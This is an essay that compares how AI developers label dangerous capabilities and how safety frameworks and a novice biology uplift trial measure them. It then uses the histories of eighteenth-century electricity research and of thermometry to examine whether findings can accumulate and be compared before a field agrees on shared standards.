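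Anthropic's wording is also cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic did not treat it as having CB-2 capabilities because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that level.

A developer with a lower tolerance for uncertainty will apply precautionary labels sooner. If readers treat these labels as measurements, its model will appear more dangerous than a less cautious developer's.

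### Which model is more dangerous

The two headline findings are not enough to answer this question. The "Critical" finding concerns cyberattacks and the "CB-1" finding concerns chemical and biological weapons, so the two labels are not levels on the same scale.

Readers can compare the biology findings slightly further. Both companies apply stronger safeguards for known weapons, and both judge that their model falls short of their upper level. This puts the models in roughly the same broad band but doesn't rank them. Nor does it show that Opus 5.5 would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, since Anthropic based its decision to withhold CB-2 on whether the model could replace scarce experts, not on whether it could run a laboratory alone. OpenAI's evidence for Astra also has gaps. For three of the four tests behind its "not Critical" judgement, OpenAI set provisional thresholds with the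 help of a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

Opus 5.5 has no cybersecurity risk level to compare. The evaluations that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 lists under the company's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment. Anthropic also tests cyber abilities, and reports no sign that Opus 5.5 can develop "novel offensive capabilities". Together with Astra's browser attack, this is some evidence that Astra is the stronger attacker, but not strong evidence. Anthropic may not mean by that phrase what OpenAI means by a new exploit, and nobody has reported testing Opus 5.5 on the same browser under the same conditions.

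Reports of what a model did are easier to compare across developers than the risk levels they assign. If Astra broke into a current browser with no expert guidance, that remains true whatever level OpenAI assigns to the result. Irregular's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is also valid, because both models faced the same challenges.

Neither company's level reflects the safeguards on the released product, such as OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities or Anthropic's extra biological safeguards on Opus 5.5. A very capable model with effective safeguards could pose less danger to the public than a weaker one without them.

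### Ratings of the policies

Some outside groups have compared the documents that contain these thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how developers identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat them, and govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or a capability level at which they would pause development.

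These scores put the twelve companies on one scale, which their own thresholds do not. But they measure how well each company wrote down its plans, and a company with a detailed policy may have a more dangerous model than a company with a poor policy. The scores also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy that was current in December 2025.

METR's survey of twelve frameworks, published the same month, records which elements each contains and gives no overall score. METR found capability thresholds in all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, so a larger translation table would have no capability thresholds to list for these three companies. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR also quotes, calls for measurable risk tiers but lets each signatory define its own.

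### Novices in a laboratory

The definitions for known weapons all depend on what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this directly. From June to August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models, and the other could use the internet but not language models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant was in.

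Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. A standard 95% interval calculated from those counts runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with the models to one 7 points higher.

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, which suggests some benefit. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but this narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with models slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

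It also tested models from mid-2025, which Astra and Opus 5.5 have long surpassed, so it can't show that either is safe. But it gives a reason to doubt tests based on questions alone. On the harder form of the virology test, OpenAI's o3, from the same period, scored about twice the experts' average of 22.1%. If beating experts on such questions translated easily into laboratory skill, novices using models of that generation would probably have done better.

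### Whether such trials could anchor the thresholds

Unlike the developers' labels, a laboratory outcome means the same thing whichever company's model the novices use. If two developers agreed on the tasks and the comparison group, each could express its lower biological threshold as a change in the number of novices who succeed.

Such a trial would still not fit the developers' definitions perfectly. OpenAI's definition uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, but Hong and colleagues compared their participants with people using the internet in 2025. Anthropic's CB-1 includes deploying a weapon, which the trial did not cover. Google DeepMind would have to combine the success rate with estimates of how many people would try and how much harm they would do. The upper levels would need trials of experts or of models working alone, and the cyber levels would need a different kind of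 test.

Another obstacle is the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, and a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The usual formula gives about 320 people in each of two groups, or 640 in total, which is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Developers release new models far too often to run a trial that large for each one.

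It would be more practical to use an occasional trial to check the cheaper tests. Researchers could run the virology questions and similar benchmarks on the same models that the novices used, and learn over several trials what score corresponds to a real gain in the laboratory. This would also provide a firmer basis for the cut-off scores that STREAM asks developers to report. Developers would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If one required stronger safeguards when a model raised novices' success by half, and another only when a model doubled it, readers could see which company was stricter.

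## Electricity research before an agreed theory

The study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century is one test of the weak claim, that findings don't accumulate without shared standards. It was Thomas Kuhn's main example of a field that lacked such standards. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn wrote that there were almost as many views of electricity in that period as there were important experimenters. In the early eighteenth century, "electricity" meant only what physicists now call static electricity.

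### What the electricians disagreed about

Experimenters typically rubbed glass or amber and watched it attract scraps of paper or metal leaf. They all agreed that this attraction was electrical, but they disagreed about which other effects were important.

Kuhn sorts the electricians into three groups. The first started from attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing. Its members tended to treat repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and they put off studying conduction, the passage of electricity from one body to another. The second, a smaller group, gave attraction and repulsion equal weight but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. The third started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid running through certain materials, which made many attractions and repulsions hard to explain.

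These preferences affected what people wrote down. Chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but almost no early histories of electricity mention this, because the bounce seemed mechanical. In 1672, Otto von Guericke described a feather that a rubbed ball of sulphur attracted and then repelled. Other experimenters had trouble reproducing such effects, and some argued that the apparent repulsion was the pull of other bodies nearby.

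Researchers disagreed less about instruments. Francis Hauksbee's hollow glass tube, about a metre long, worked so much more reliably than earlier devices that it soon became standard. Measurement was much harder, and people who tried to weigh electrical forces with ordinary pan balances found no simple pattern.

The electricians also disagreed about what an explanation should be. Most looked for a hidden cause, such as currents of air or a fine electrical matter streaming out of the rubbed body. Charles Du Fay, a chemist at the Paris Academy of Sciences, thought researchers had to bring the many effects under a few simple rules before they could find the causes.

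### From Gray to Franklin

In 1729, Stephen Gray found that he could pass the electrical power of a rubbed tube to other bodies, including some that rubbing alone did not electrify. *Sparks and Lightning* describes how Gray and his collaborator Wheler hung a boy from the ceiling and electrified him, and every part of his body then attracted objects. In such demonstrations, the boy hung from silk cords, which did not carry the electricity away. EBSCO's *Du Fay Discovers Two Kinds of Electric Charge* credits Gray with distinguishing conductors from insulators.

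Du Fay took an interest in Gray's reports in 1733. Since 1600, electricians had kept lists of the materials that became electric when rubbed and those that did not. Du Fay found the lists unconvincing and tested every material he could get. He ran the royal botanical garden, and its collections gave him a great many to test. Earlier writers had noticed that warmth and dryness helped, so he made his samples extremely warm and dry. He moved one material after another from the "non-electric" list to the "electric" one. He concluded that everything he could rub became electric except metals, and that every body could receive electricity from another, with the possible exception of flame.

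He then turned to repulsion. By rearranging nearby bodies, he showed that their pull could not explain the repulsion. To find out when bodies attract and when they repel, he varied how and how strongly he electrified them, their size and material, what they rested on and the distance between them. The results were confusing, but he found one rule. An electrified body attracts an unelectrified one, passes electricity to it and then repels it. The rule covered only pairs in which one body had electrified the other.

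In the decisive experiment, Du Fay floated a piece of gold leaf above an electrified glass tube, which repelled it, and then brought other electrified bodies near the leaf. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a resin, attracted it. Du Fay wrote that this bewildered him. He tested many other materials, found that they fell into two classes, and proposed that there were two electricities, "vitreous" (from glass) and "resinous". Bodies with the same electricity repel each other, and bodies with different electricities attract. His earlier rule became a special case, since a body receives the same kind of electricity as the body that electrifies it.

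In 1745 and 1746, at least two experimenters independently invented the Leyden jar, a device for storing electricity. It was a glass jar with one conductor inside, such as water, and another outside, such as metal foil or the experimenter's hand. According to Kuhn, the jar came from electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid and tried to bottle it.

Around 1750, Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar with a theory of a single fluid. He held that every body normally contains some of it, and that rubbing moves it from one body to another without creating or destroying any. He called a body positive if it had too much fluid and negative if it had too little. In his theory, charging the jar produces a surplus on one side of the glass and an equal shortage on the other.

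Most of these findings outlasted the theories that their discoverers or their rivals held.

| Finding | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Electricity passes through some materials and not others (Gray) | Survived |
| Rubbing electrifies every material except metals (Du Fay) | Survived without the exception, because rubbing also charges a metal object if an insulating handle stops the charge from escaping |
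| Like electricities repel and unlike electricities attract (Du Fay) | Survived, with "positive" and "negative" replacing his names |
| A body's material alone decides which electricity it gets from rubbing (Du Fay) | Failed, because the result also depends on what rubs it |
| A glass jar with conductors inside and outside stores electricity | Survived, although electricity does not fill the jar as a liquid would |
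| Rubbing moves electricity without creating or destroying it (Franklin) | Survived as the conservation of charge |
| There is only one electrical fluid (Franklin) | Failed, because matter contains both positive and negative charges |

### Kuhn's account

Kuhn thought electrical researchers before Franklin lacked a paradigm. He used the word to mean a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve.

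Without a paradigm, researchers have little reason to think one fact more relevant than another, so they collect what is easy to find. Kuhn called this fact-gathering "nearly random" compared with what comes later. He took examples from the natural histories that Francis Bacon inspired in the seventeenth century. The histories of heat listed a revealing fact, that mixing substances can produce heat, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for anyone to explain at the time.

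Before a field agrees on a theory, researchers form schools, each emphasising the effects that its own theory explains best. Writers can take little for granted, so each has to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and they write as much in response to rival schools as about nature. This usually ends when one school wins. In electricity, the winning school treated electricity as a fluid. Its members had concentrated on conduction, which led them to the Leyden jar, and Franklin's explanation of the jar became the best argument for his theory.

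Once electricians agreed on the foundations, they could take on narrower and more exact work. They built more sensitive detectors and found reliable ways to measure charge. Charles Coulomb then worked out how the force between two small charged bodies depends on distance. Kuhn argued that Coulomb could not have designed his apparatus without the agreed theory, because Coulomb was looking for a simple law describing how particles of electric fluid act on each other at a distance. Kuhn called such work "normal science" and thought it was cumulative because researchers no longer had to defend their starting points.

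The agreement was never complete. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed a two-fluid version of Franklin's theory, and electricians remained divided for many years. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides carried on with the same research. Some electricians never accepted either version. One was Jean-Antoine Nollet, who had worked for Du Fay early in his career, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 200 literally electrified monks in the service of science* recounts, and who by mid-century was the most influential electrician in continental Europe. Franklin later wrote that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

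Kuhn acknowledged that knowledge accumulated before Franklin, since electricians in the 1730s knew far more about electrical effects than anyone had in the sixteenth century. He thought that electricians discovered few new kinds of effect in the 50 years after 1740. On his account, the main benefit of the paradigm was therefore much more detailed and precise knowledge of effects that people mostly knew already.

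### What Kuhn meant by "incommensurable"

Kuhn used "incommensurable" to describe theories on either side of a scientific revolution, in which one paradigm replaces another. Electrical researchers before Franklin had no paradigm to replace, so their lack of agreement was a different problem from incommensurability.

Kuhn's early version of incommensurability was broad. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds three elements in it. Supporters of rival paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as a solution. They also use some of the same words with different meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which covered the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's. Finally, they work "in different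 worlds", in Kuhn's phrase, because their training affects what they see. Even in 1962 Kuhn limited the claim. He wrote in *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, another chapter of the book, that after a revolution the scientist's world seems incommensurable with the old one only "here and there".

By the early 1980s, Kuhn was defending a narrower version, which he called local incommensurability. On this view, most words that two theories share keep their meanings, and translation fails only for small groups of terms that depend on one another. His example was phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. They explained it using the words "principle" and "element" in senses that modern chemistry no longer has. A modern chemist can often say what they were referring to in a particular experiment, but can't replace "phlogiston" with the same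 modern phrase everywhere. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn therefore distinguished translating an old theory, which he thought impossible, from interpreting it, which he thought possible and necessary, and which requires historians to learn the older vocabulary as they would a foreign language.

Kuhn claimed that he had meant the local version all along. Sankey thinks the later view has little in common with the original. He also points out that a change in meaning isn't enough to prevent translation, because a phrase can often replace a missing word. Translation fails only if one theory's terms can't be defined in the other.

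Neither version implies that theories can't be compared. Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, where it describes lengths such as the side and diagonal of a square. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. If a unit fitted p times into the diagonal and q times into the side, then p² would equal 2q², which is impossible for whole numbers above zero. But we can still compare the two lengths as precisely as we like. For example, the diagonal is between 1.4142 and 1.4143 times as long as the side.

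Scientists can compare theories whose terms differ in meaning if they can identify what the terms refer to. Du Fay's "vitreous" and Franklin's "positive" don't mean the same thing, since only Franklin's word implies a surplus of fluid. But both applied to the electricity of a glass tube rubbed in the usual way, so an experimenter could check both men's predictions on the same tube.

Comparing theories may still not settle which is better. Kuhn thought that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope but can reasonably weigh them differently, which philosophers call methodological incommensurability. Two people can therefore accept the same results and prefer different theories. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the results themselves can't be validly compared.

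### Steinle and exploratory experiments

The historian Friedrich Steinle, whose work on Du Fay includes *Concept Formation and the Limits of Justification* (2006), gives a different account of research without an agreed theory. He argues mainly against the view, which he associates with Karl Popper, that experiments only test hypotheses. But his account also conflicts with Kuhn's description of early fact-gathering.

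Steinle uses the term "exploratory experimentation" for research in which people vary as many conditions as they can, to learn which ones an effect depends on, and then look for general rules. If their existing concepts don't allow a general rule, they change the concepts. Du Fay didn't need a new concept for his work on the lists of materials, but he needed one for attraction and repulsion, because they followed no general rule as long as everyone spoke of a single electricity.

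Steinle interprets the two electricities as a way of classifying effects, from which Du Fay deliberately excluded theories about hidden causes. People with different theories could therefore use the same classification. Pieter van Musschenbroek's 1739 textbook presented the two electricities as known from experience, and Johann Gabriel Doppelmayr made them part of the definition of electricity in 1744. Georg Bose, whose machine with a spinning glass globe produced much stronger effects than the tube, also relied on them. These are only three authors, but all took up Du Fay's result before Franklin had a theory.

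Steinle's reading of Du Fay's proposal fits Du Fay's own insistence on finding rules before causes better than EBSCO's description of it as a "two-fluid theory" does. If Du Fay had proposed two fluids, Franklin's single fluid would have contradicted him. But Franklin never disputed that there were two electrical states, and his theory was an attempt to explain them.

Steinle finds the same kind of work in other periods, including Wilhelm Röntgen's first experiments on X-rays in 1895. After the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, physicists systematically varied the make-up of the materials because existing theory gave them little help. Steinle does not draw a sharp line between exploration and testing a theory, and thinks a researcher often switches between them.

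### How the two readings fit the evidence

"Nearly random" is a fair description of the natural histories of heat, but not of Du Fay's experiments. Kuhn thought that each school's theory partly determined which problems its members studied, so he might have replied that Du Fay had direction because he belonged to a school. But the conditions Du Fay varied were mostly practical ones, such as warmth, dryness, distance and material, and an experimenter could think of them without a theory of electrical matter.

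Du Fay's rule was also more general than Franklin's later theory, the paradigm that supposedly put the field in order. On Franklin's theory, two positive bodies repel each other because both have a surplus of fluid. Two negative bodies also repel each other, but both are short of fluid, so the theory gave no obvious reason for this. Kuhn himself noted that Franklin never quite explained it. Du Fay's rule had covered the case since 1733, because two negative bodies, which he called resinous, have the same electricity.

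Kuhn's account is stronger on measurement. Du Fay could say whether two bodies would attract or repel, but nobody could say how strongly until Coulomb. Earlier failures with pan balances suggest that careful work was not enough without some idea of what to measure. Even so, the dispute over whether electricity was one fluid or two shows that electricians didn't need to agree on the whole theory, only on the effects and on the idea of a quantity of electricity that could pass between bodies.

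The weak claim is therefore too broad for this case. Electricians learned about kinds of effect before they agreed on a theory, though they mostly learned about amounts afterwards. Du Fay repeated earlier experimenters' tests under his own conditions, so he didn't need them to have agreed on how warm or dry their materials should be. But electricians already used the same kind of glass tube, and they all recognised attraction as a sign of electricity.

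Du Fay's success is a single case, so it can't show how often exploratory work succeeds. He also had unusual resources, and historians are more likely to study findings that lasted. Neither Kuhn's argument nor Steinle's uses a count of how many findings from the period later failed or were forgotten.

### The "pre-paradigmatic" label in AI alignment

Some AI researchers apply Kuhn's idea to their own field. Dovetail is a group that works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they behave. Its page *Pre-paradigmatic* says that people often call both agent foundations and AI alignment in general pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have no generally accepted concepts, theories or methods. Dovetail thinks researchers do broadly agree on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm, so it frames many of its projects as finding definitions or clearing up confusion. Others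 infer that the field should deliberately build agreement on the foundations of its different research programmes. Critics of the label reply that alignment researchers already agree on their goal much more than on how to reach it, so a model based on physics may not fit.

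## Thermometers before an agreed temperature scale

Researchers who studied electricity made most of their quantitative findings after they had agreed on a theory. The people who made temperature measurable had no agreed theory of heat until the middle of the nineteenth century, so their work is a better test of whether measurement requires such a theory first. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker marked degrees by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

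In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang examined how scientists got out of this position. NYU lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, reproduce many of its tables and quotations.

### The circle

A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, or the pressure of a gas, and its maker has to turn that into degrees. The usual method is to mark the height at freezing and at boiling and divide the distance between them equally:

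temperature = 100 × (height − height at freezing) / (height at boiling − height at freezing)

This formula is correct only if the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, an experimenter has to compare the liquid's height with the true temperature at many points. But measuring the true temperature requires a trusted thermometer, which would need the same check.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). We want to know a quantity X that we can't observe, so we infer it from a quantity Y that we can, using a law X = f(Y). We can't test the law by experiment, because that would require knowing X already.

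One answer is to choose a liquid and define temperature by its expansion. No experiment could then prove the choice wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists have usually chosen their standards based on evidence and later replaced them with better ones.

### Fixed points

Before dividing a scale into degrees, makers needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included melting butter, deep caves, the heat of human blood, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still.

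Testing a fixed point doesn't require a numbered scale. A thermoscope, a tube of liquid without numbers, can show whether the liquid returns to the same mark each time ice melts. People first trusted thermoscopes because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, then later used them to correct their own sensations. For example, caves feel cooler in summer than in winter, but a thermoscope shows that they are warmer in summer. Under Chang's "principle of respect", a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to be credible, but people can use it to correct the old one in particular cases.

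The temperature of boiling water varied, though it had seemed an obvious fixed point. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, describes a thermometer from the 1750s with two boiling points, at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Around 1770, Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, slowly heated water in a narrow-necked flask, and the water's temperature fluctuated, reaching as high as 103°C. He suspected that dissolved air was making water bubble too early, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before it exploded into steam.

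The container also affected the boiling point. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported in the 1810s that water boiled at 101.2°C in glass and at exactly 100°C in metal. Chang repeated several of these experiments and found differences of about 3°C between vessels. When he removed the air from the water, it reached 108 or 109°C.

All these experimenters used thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at a fixed temperature. The experimenters could still use these thermometers to test that assumption. If someone marks "100" on a thermometer in water boiling in a metal pot, and the thermometer's liquid then rises above that mark in water boiling in a glass pot, the water boils at different temperatures in the two pots, whatever number is written at the mark.

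In 1776, the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on fixed points, chaired by Henry Cavendish and including De Luc. It recommended a standard air pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury, because the boiling point changes with pressure. Its 1777 report also stated that steam gave more stable results than boiling water, according to the University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* The committee had no agreed explanation for this, and De Luc doubted that steam could be steadier than the water it came from. But in 1842, François Marcet found that even when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

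Even the temperature of steam is not perfectly fixed. Around 1880, John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without condensing if the air contains no dust. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air contains plenty of dust, so experimenters had used it reliably for a century without knowing all the conditions that kept it reliable.

### Mercury, alcohol and water

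With two fixed points, makers could set every thermometer to read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam. Thermometers filled with different liquids still disagreed between those points, as these figures from Chang's book show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids could be expanding evenly, but the table can't show which. If alcohol were the reference instead of mercury, mercury's expansion would look uneven.

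De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing water, in experiments he published in 1772. If equal amounts of water at 0° and 100° are mixed without losing heat, he reasoned, the true temperature of the mixture must be 50°. Other proportions give other known temperatures:

true temperature = (amount₁ × temperature₁ + amount₂ × temperature₂) / (amount₁ + amount₂)

De Luc could then see which liquid gave the calculated answer. His scale had 80 degrees between ice and boiling water, so an equal mixture should have read 40.

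| Thermometer | Reading at a calculated 40 |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 |
| Alcohol | 33.7 |
| Water | 19.2 |

De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his formula assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming, whether it is cold or hot (in modern terms, that its specific heat is constant). Checking this takes a trusted thermometer, so his argument was still circular, though the unchecked assumption was now about water instead of mercury.

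Critics had reasons to doubt the assumption. Many scientists then thought of heat as a substance called caloric. John Dalton pointed out in 1808 that hot and cold water shrink slightly when mixed. In his theory, a smaller volume has less capacity for caloric, so the same amount of caloric makes it hotter. This implied that De Luc's mixtures were warmer than he had calculated. René-Just Haüy, using a different caloric theory, had argued in 1803 that they were cooler. Scientists had to agree on a theory of heat before De Luc's experiment could settle which thermometer was right, but they couldn't test the theories properly without already knowing that.

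Gases seemed more promising, because Gay-Lussac and Dalton both found in 1802 that different gases expand by about the same fraction when heated. Many scientists inferred that gases expand evenly. Chang objects that all gases could expand unevenly in the same way. As late as 1842, the Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Thermometer* held that every substance properly tested expanded faster than the heat in it increased, and gave air as a remarkable example.

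### Regnault's test

In work published in 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability, and set aside the question of which thermometer was true. If two mercury thermometers give different readings in the same bath, we can tell without a theory of heat that they can't both be right.

Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass, and the NYU slides reproduce his results. The table below shows how far, in °C, each mercury thermometer read above or below an air thermometer.

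| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | No reading | No reading |

Two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at the highest temperature. Regnault then filled two air thermometers to different pressures, about 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to roughly 340°C. He concluded that the air thermometer was the only one an experimenter could use with confidence above 100°C.

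Small differences in how glass expands affect a mercury thermometer's reading much more than an air thermometer's, because air expands far more than mercury. Between the freezing and boiling points of water, air expands by about 37%. Mercury expands by one part in 55, or 1.8%, according to Regnault's figures in the 1860 edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica.

### What comparability can and cannot show

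The test can prove that a type of thermometer is inconsistent. Its one assumption, which Chang calls the principle of single value, is that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang doesn't think logic or experience can justify this principle, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure anything without it.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a thermometer is accurate. If every maker of air thermometers relabelled the scale by squaring each reading and dividing by 100, the fixed points would still be 0 and 100, but the old 50 would become 25. The relabelled thermometers would agree with each other about as well as before. The two scales can't both rise evenly with temperature, but agreement between instruments is no reason to prefer either one.

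The result also depends on what counts as a type of thermometer. Air thermometers passed the consistency test, but gas thermometers treated as a single type would have failed, because Regnault found that an air thermometer and a sulphur dioxide thermometer differed by almost 3 degrees near 320°C. A supporter of mercury could likewise have asked to count each kind of glass as a separate type. That might have made mercury thermometers consistent within each type, but it would have left several mercury scales and no reason to choose one over another.

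Regnault was also lucky that one common type of thermometer did clearly better than its main rival. If mercury and air thermometers had both passed his test but still disagreed with each other, or if both had failed, the test would not have produced a standard. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that he could always have varied another condition, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

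### Thomson's absolute scale

By 1848, careful experimenters were converting their readings to the scale of the air thermometer. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory*, published that year, William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) accepted that this let people in different places compare their results exactly. But the scale still depended on the properties of air, and he called it "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

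He found one in Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from a hot body, passes heat to a cold one and does work. Carnot had shown that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine uses steam, air or anything else. Thomson first proposed making each degree the interval over which a unit of heat yields the same work. On this scale, 50° on the familiar air thermometer became about 53.3°.

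James Joule then persuaded Thomson that an engine turns some of its heat into work, which Carnot's theory had not allowed for. In 1854, Thomson adopted a new definition:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat that a perfect engine takes in at absolute temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at absolute temperature T₂. If the engine takes in four units of heat and gives out three, T₁ is four-thirds of T₂.

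Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson needed another way to measure these temperatures. He argued that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show them exactly. Joule and Thomson estimated how far real gases depart from the ideal by forcing them through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would keep the same temperature, but real gases generally cool slightly, and the amount of cooling shows how much to correct the thermometer. For air, the correction was about 0.04 degrees or less between 0 and 100°C and about 0.4 degrees at 300°C. Regnault's consistent thermometer had therefore been close to the later absolute scale, although his test could not have shown that.

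### Epistemic iteration

Joule and Thomson had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so they used uncorrected instruments to find the correction. Chang argues that this kind of circularity is harmless if each round improves on the last. In this process, which he calls epistemic iteration, scientists accept a provisional standard, use it to make discoveries, and then use the discoveries to correct the standard.

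Regnault had worked in a similar way. His air thermometers contained a little air in thin connecting tubes, and he measured its temperature with mercury thermometers, the type he was about to reject. This was reasonable because a small error in the temperature of so little air hardly mattered, and because mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures. He also tested whether the final readings agreed, so he didn't have to prove beforehand that every component was accurate.

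In 1887, Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier made the iteration explicit, as the NYU slides describe. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where p is pressure, v is volume, R is a constant, T is absolute temperature and φ is the gas's departure from the ideal. Joule and Thomson's experiments gave an estimate of φ:

φ = 0.001173 × (p / p₀) × (T₀ / T)³

Here p₀ is standard pressure and T₀ is the absolute temperature of melting ice. Calculating either T or φ requires the other, so one puts the uncorrected air reading into the second formula, uses the result to correct the thermometer, and repeats with the corrected reading.

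This process converges. At a fixed pressure, each round multiplies the error in T by about 3φ. At standard pressure and the freezing point, φ is 0.001173, so each round leaves less than 1/280 of the previous error. At 300°C, φ is even smaller, and an initial error of 0.4 degrees falls below a thousandth of a degree after one round. If φ had been larger than about one-third, the errors could have grown. This calculation takes the formula for φ as given, but scientists also had to re-estimate the formula from corrected temperatures.

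### What the experimenters shared

In terms of the five layers, the "tasks" in thermometry are the situations where people take readings, such as melting ice or a hot bath.

| Stage | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Halley's complaint, 1693 | The phenomenon, roughly, from the feeling of hot and cold | Tasks, protocol, reporting format and scale |
| Royal Society report, 1777 | Ice and boiling water as common tasks, with a recommended protocol for the boiling point | How to number the temperatures in between |
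| Regnault's tests, 1840s | The same baths and procedure for every instrument he compared | Which scale was true, and what heat was |
| Thomson's first paper, 1848 | The air thermometer's scale, and the habit of reporting results on it | Whether any scale could be independent of a substance |
| Thomson's second definition, 1854 | A definition of the scale independent of any substance, for those who accepted the new theory of heat | How best to put the definition into practice |

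Some findings about temperature could be compared without shared standards, unless "standards" includes even the conditions one experimenter sets in his own laboratory. Regnault validly compared mercury thermometers with each other before anyone had established a true scale. He needed only the same bath, the same fixed points and a common procedure, all of which he could supply himself. De Luc's finding that water with its air removed gets hotter than ordinary water before it boils also survived every later change of scale.

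The weak claim is better supported. Scientists accumulated findings before they had a final standard, but at almost every stage they agreed on one more thing, and later work depended on those agreements. Without reliable fixed points, Regnault could not have told whether two thermometers disagreed because of their glass or because their makers had marked them differently. The history of thermometry therefore supports developing standards gradually alongside findings more than it supports doing without standards.

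Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists usually accept a law long before they can measure accurately enough to test it. Regnault is at least a partial exception, because he made temperature measurements more reliable without depending on any theory of heat.

### Whether iteration has to converge

Chang's definition doesn't guarantee that repeated corrections will shrink, or that different instruments will converge on the same temperature. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction because it was small. Strictly, they should have continued and shown that the corrections shrank for every gas, and that all the gases led to the same temperature. Chang accepts that scientists can't justify every step in advance, and asks only that each stage improve on the one before.

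Philosophers disagree about what it means when the results converge. Chang thinks progress can't mean getting closer to a true value, because an abstract quantity such as absolute temperature has no definite values until scientists find a way to measure it. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts the history but rejects this conclusion. He argues that repeated measurements agree ever more closely only if something in the world is stable, whatever definitions people choose.

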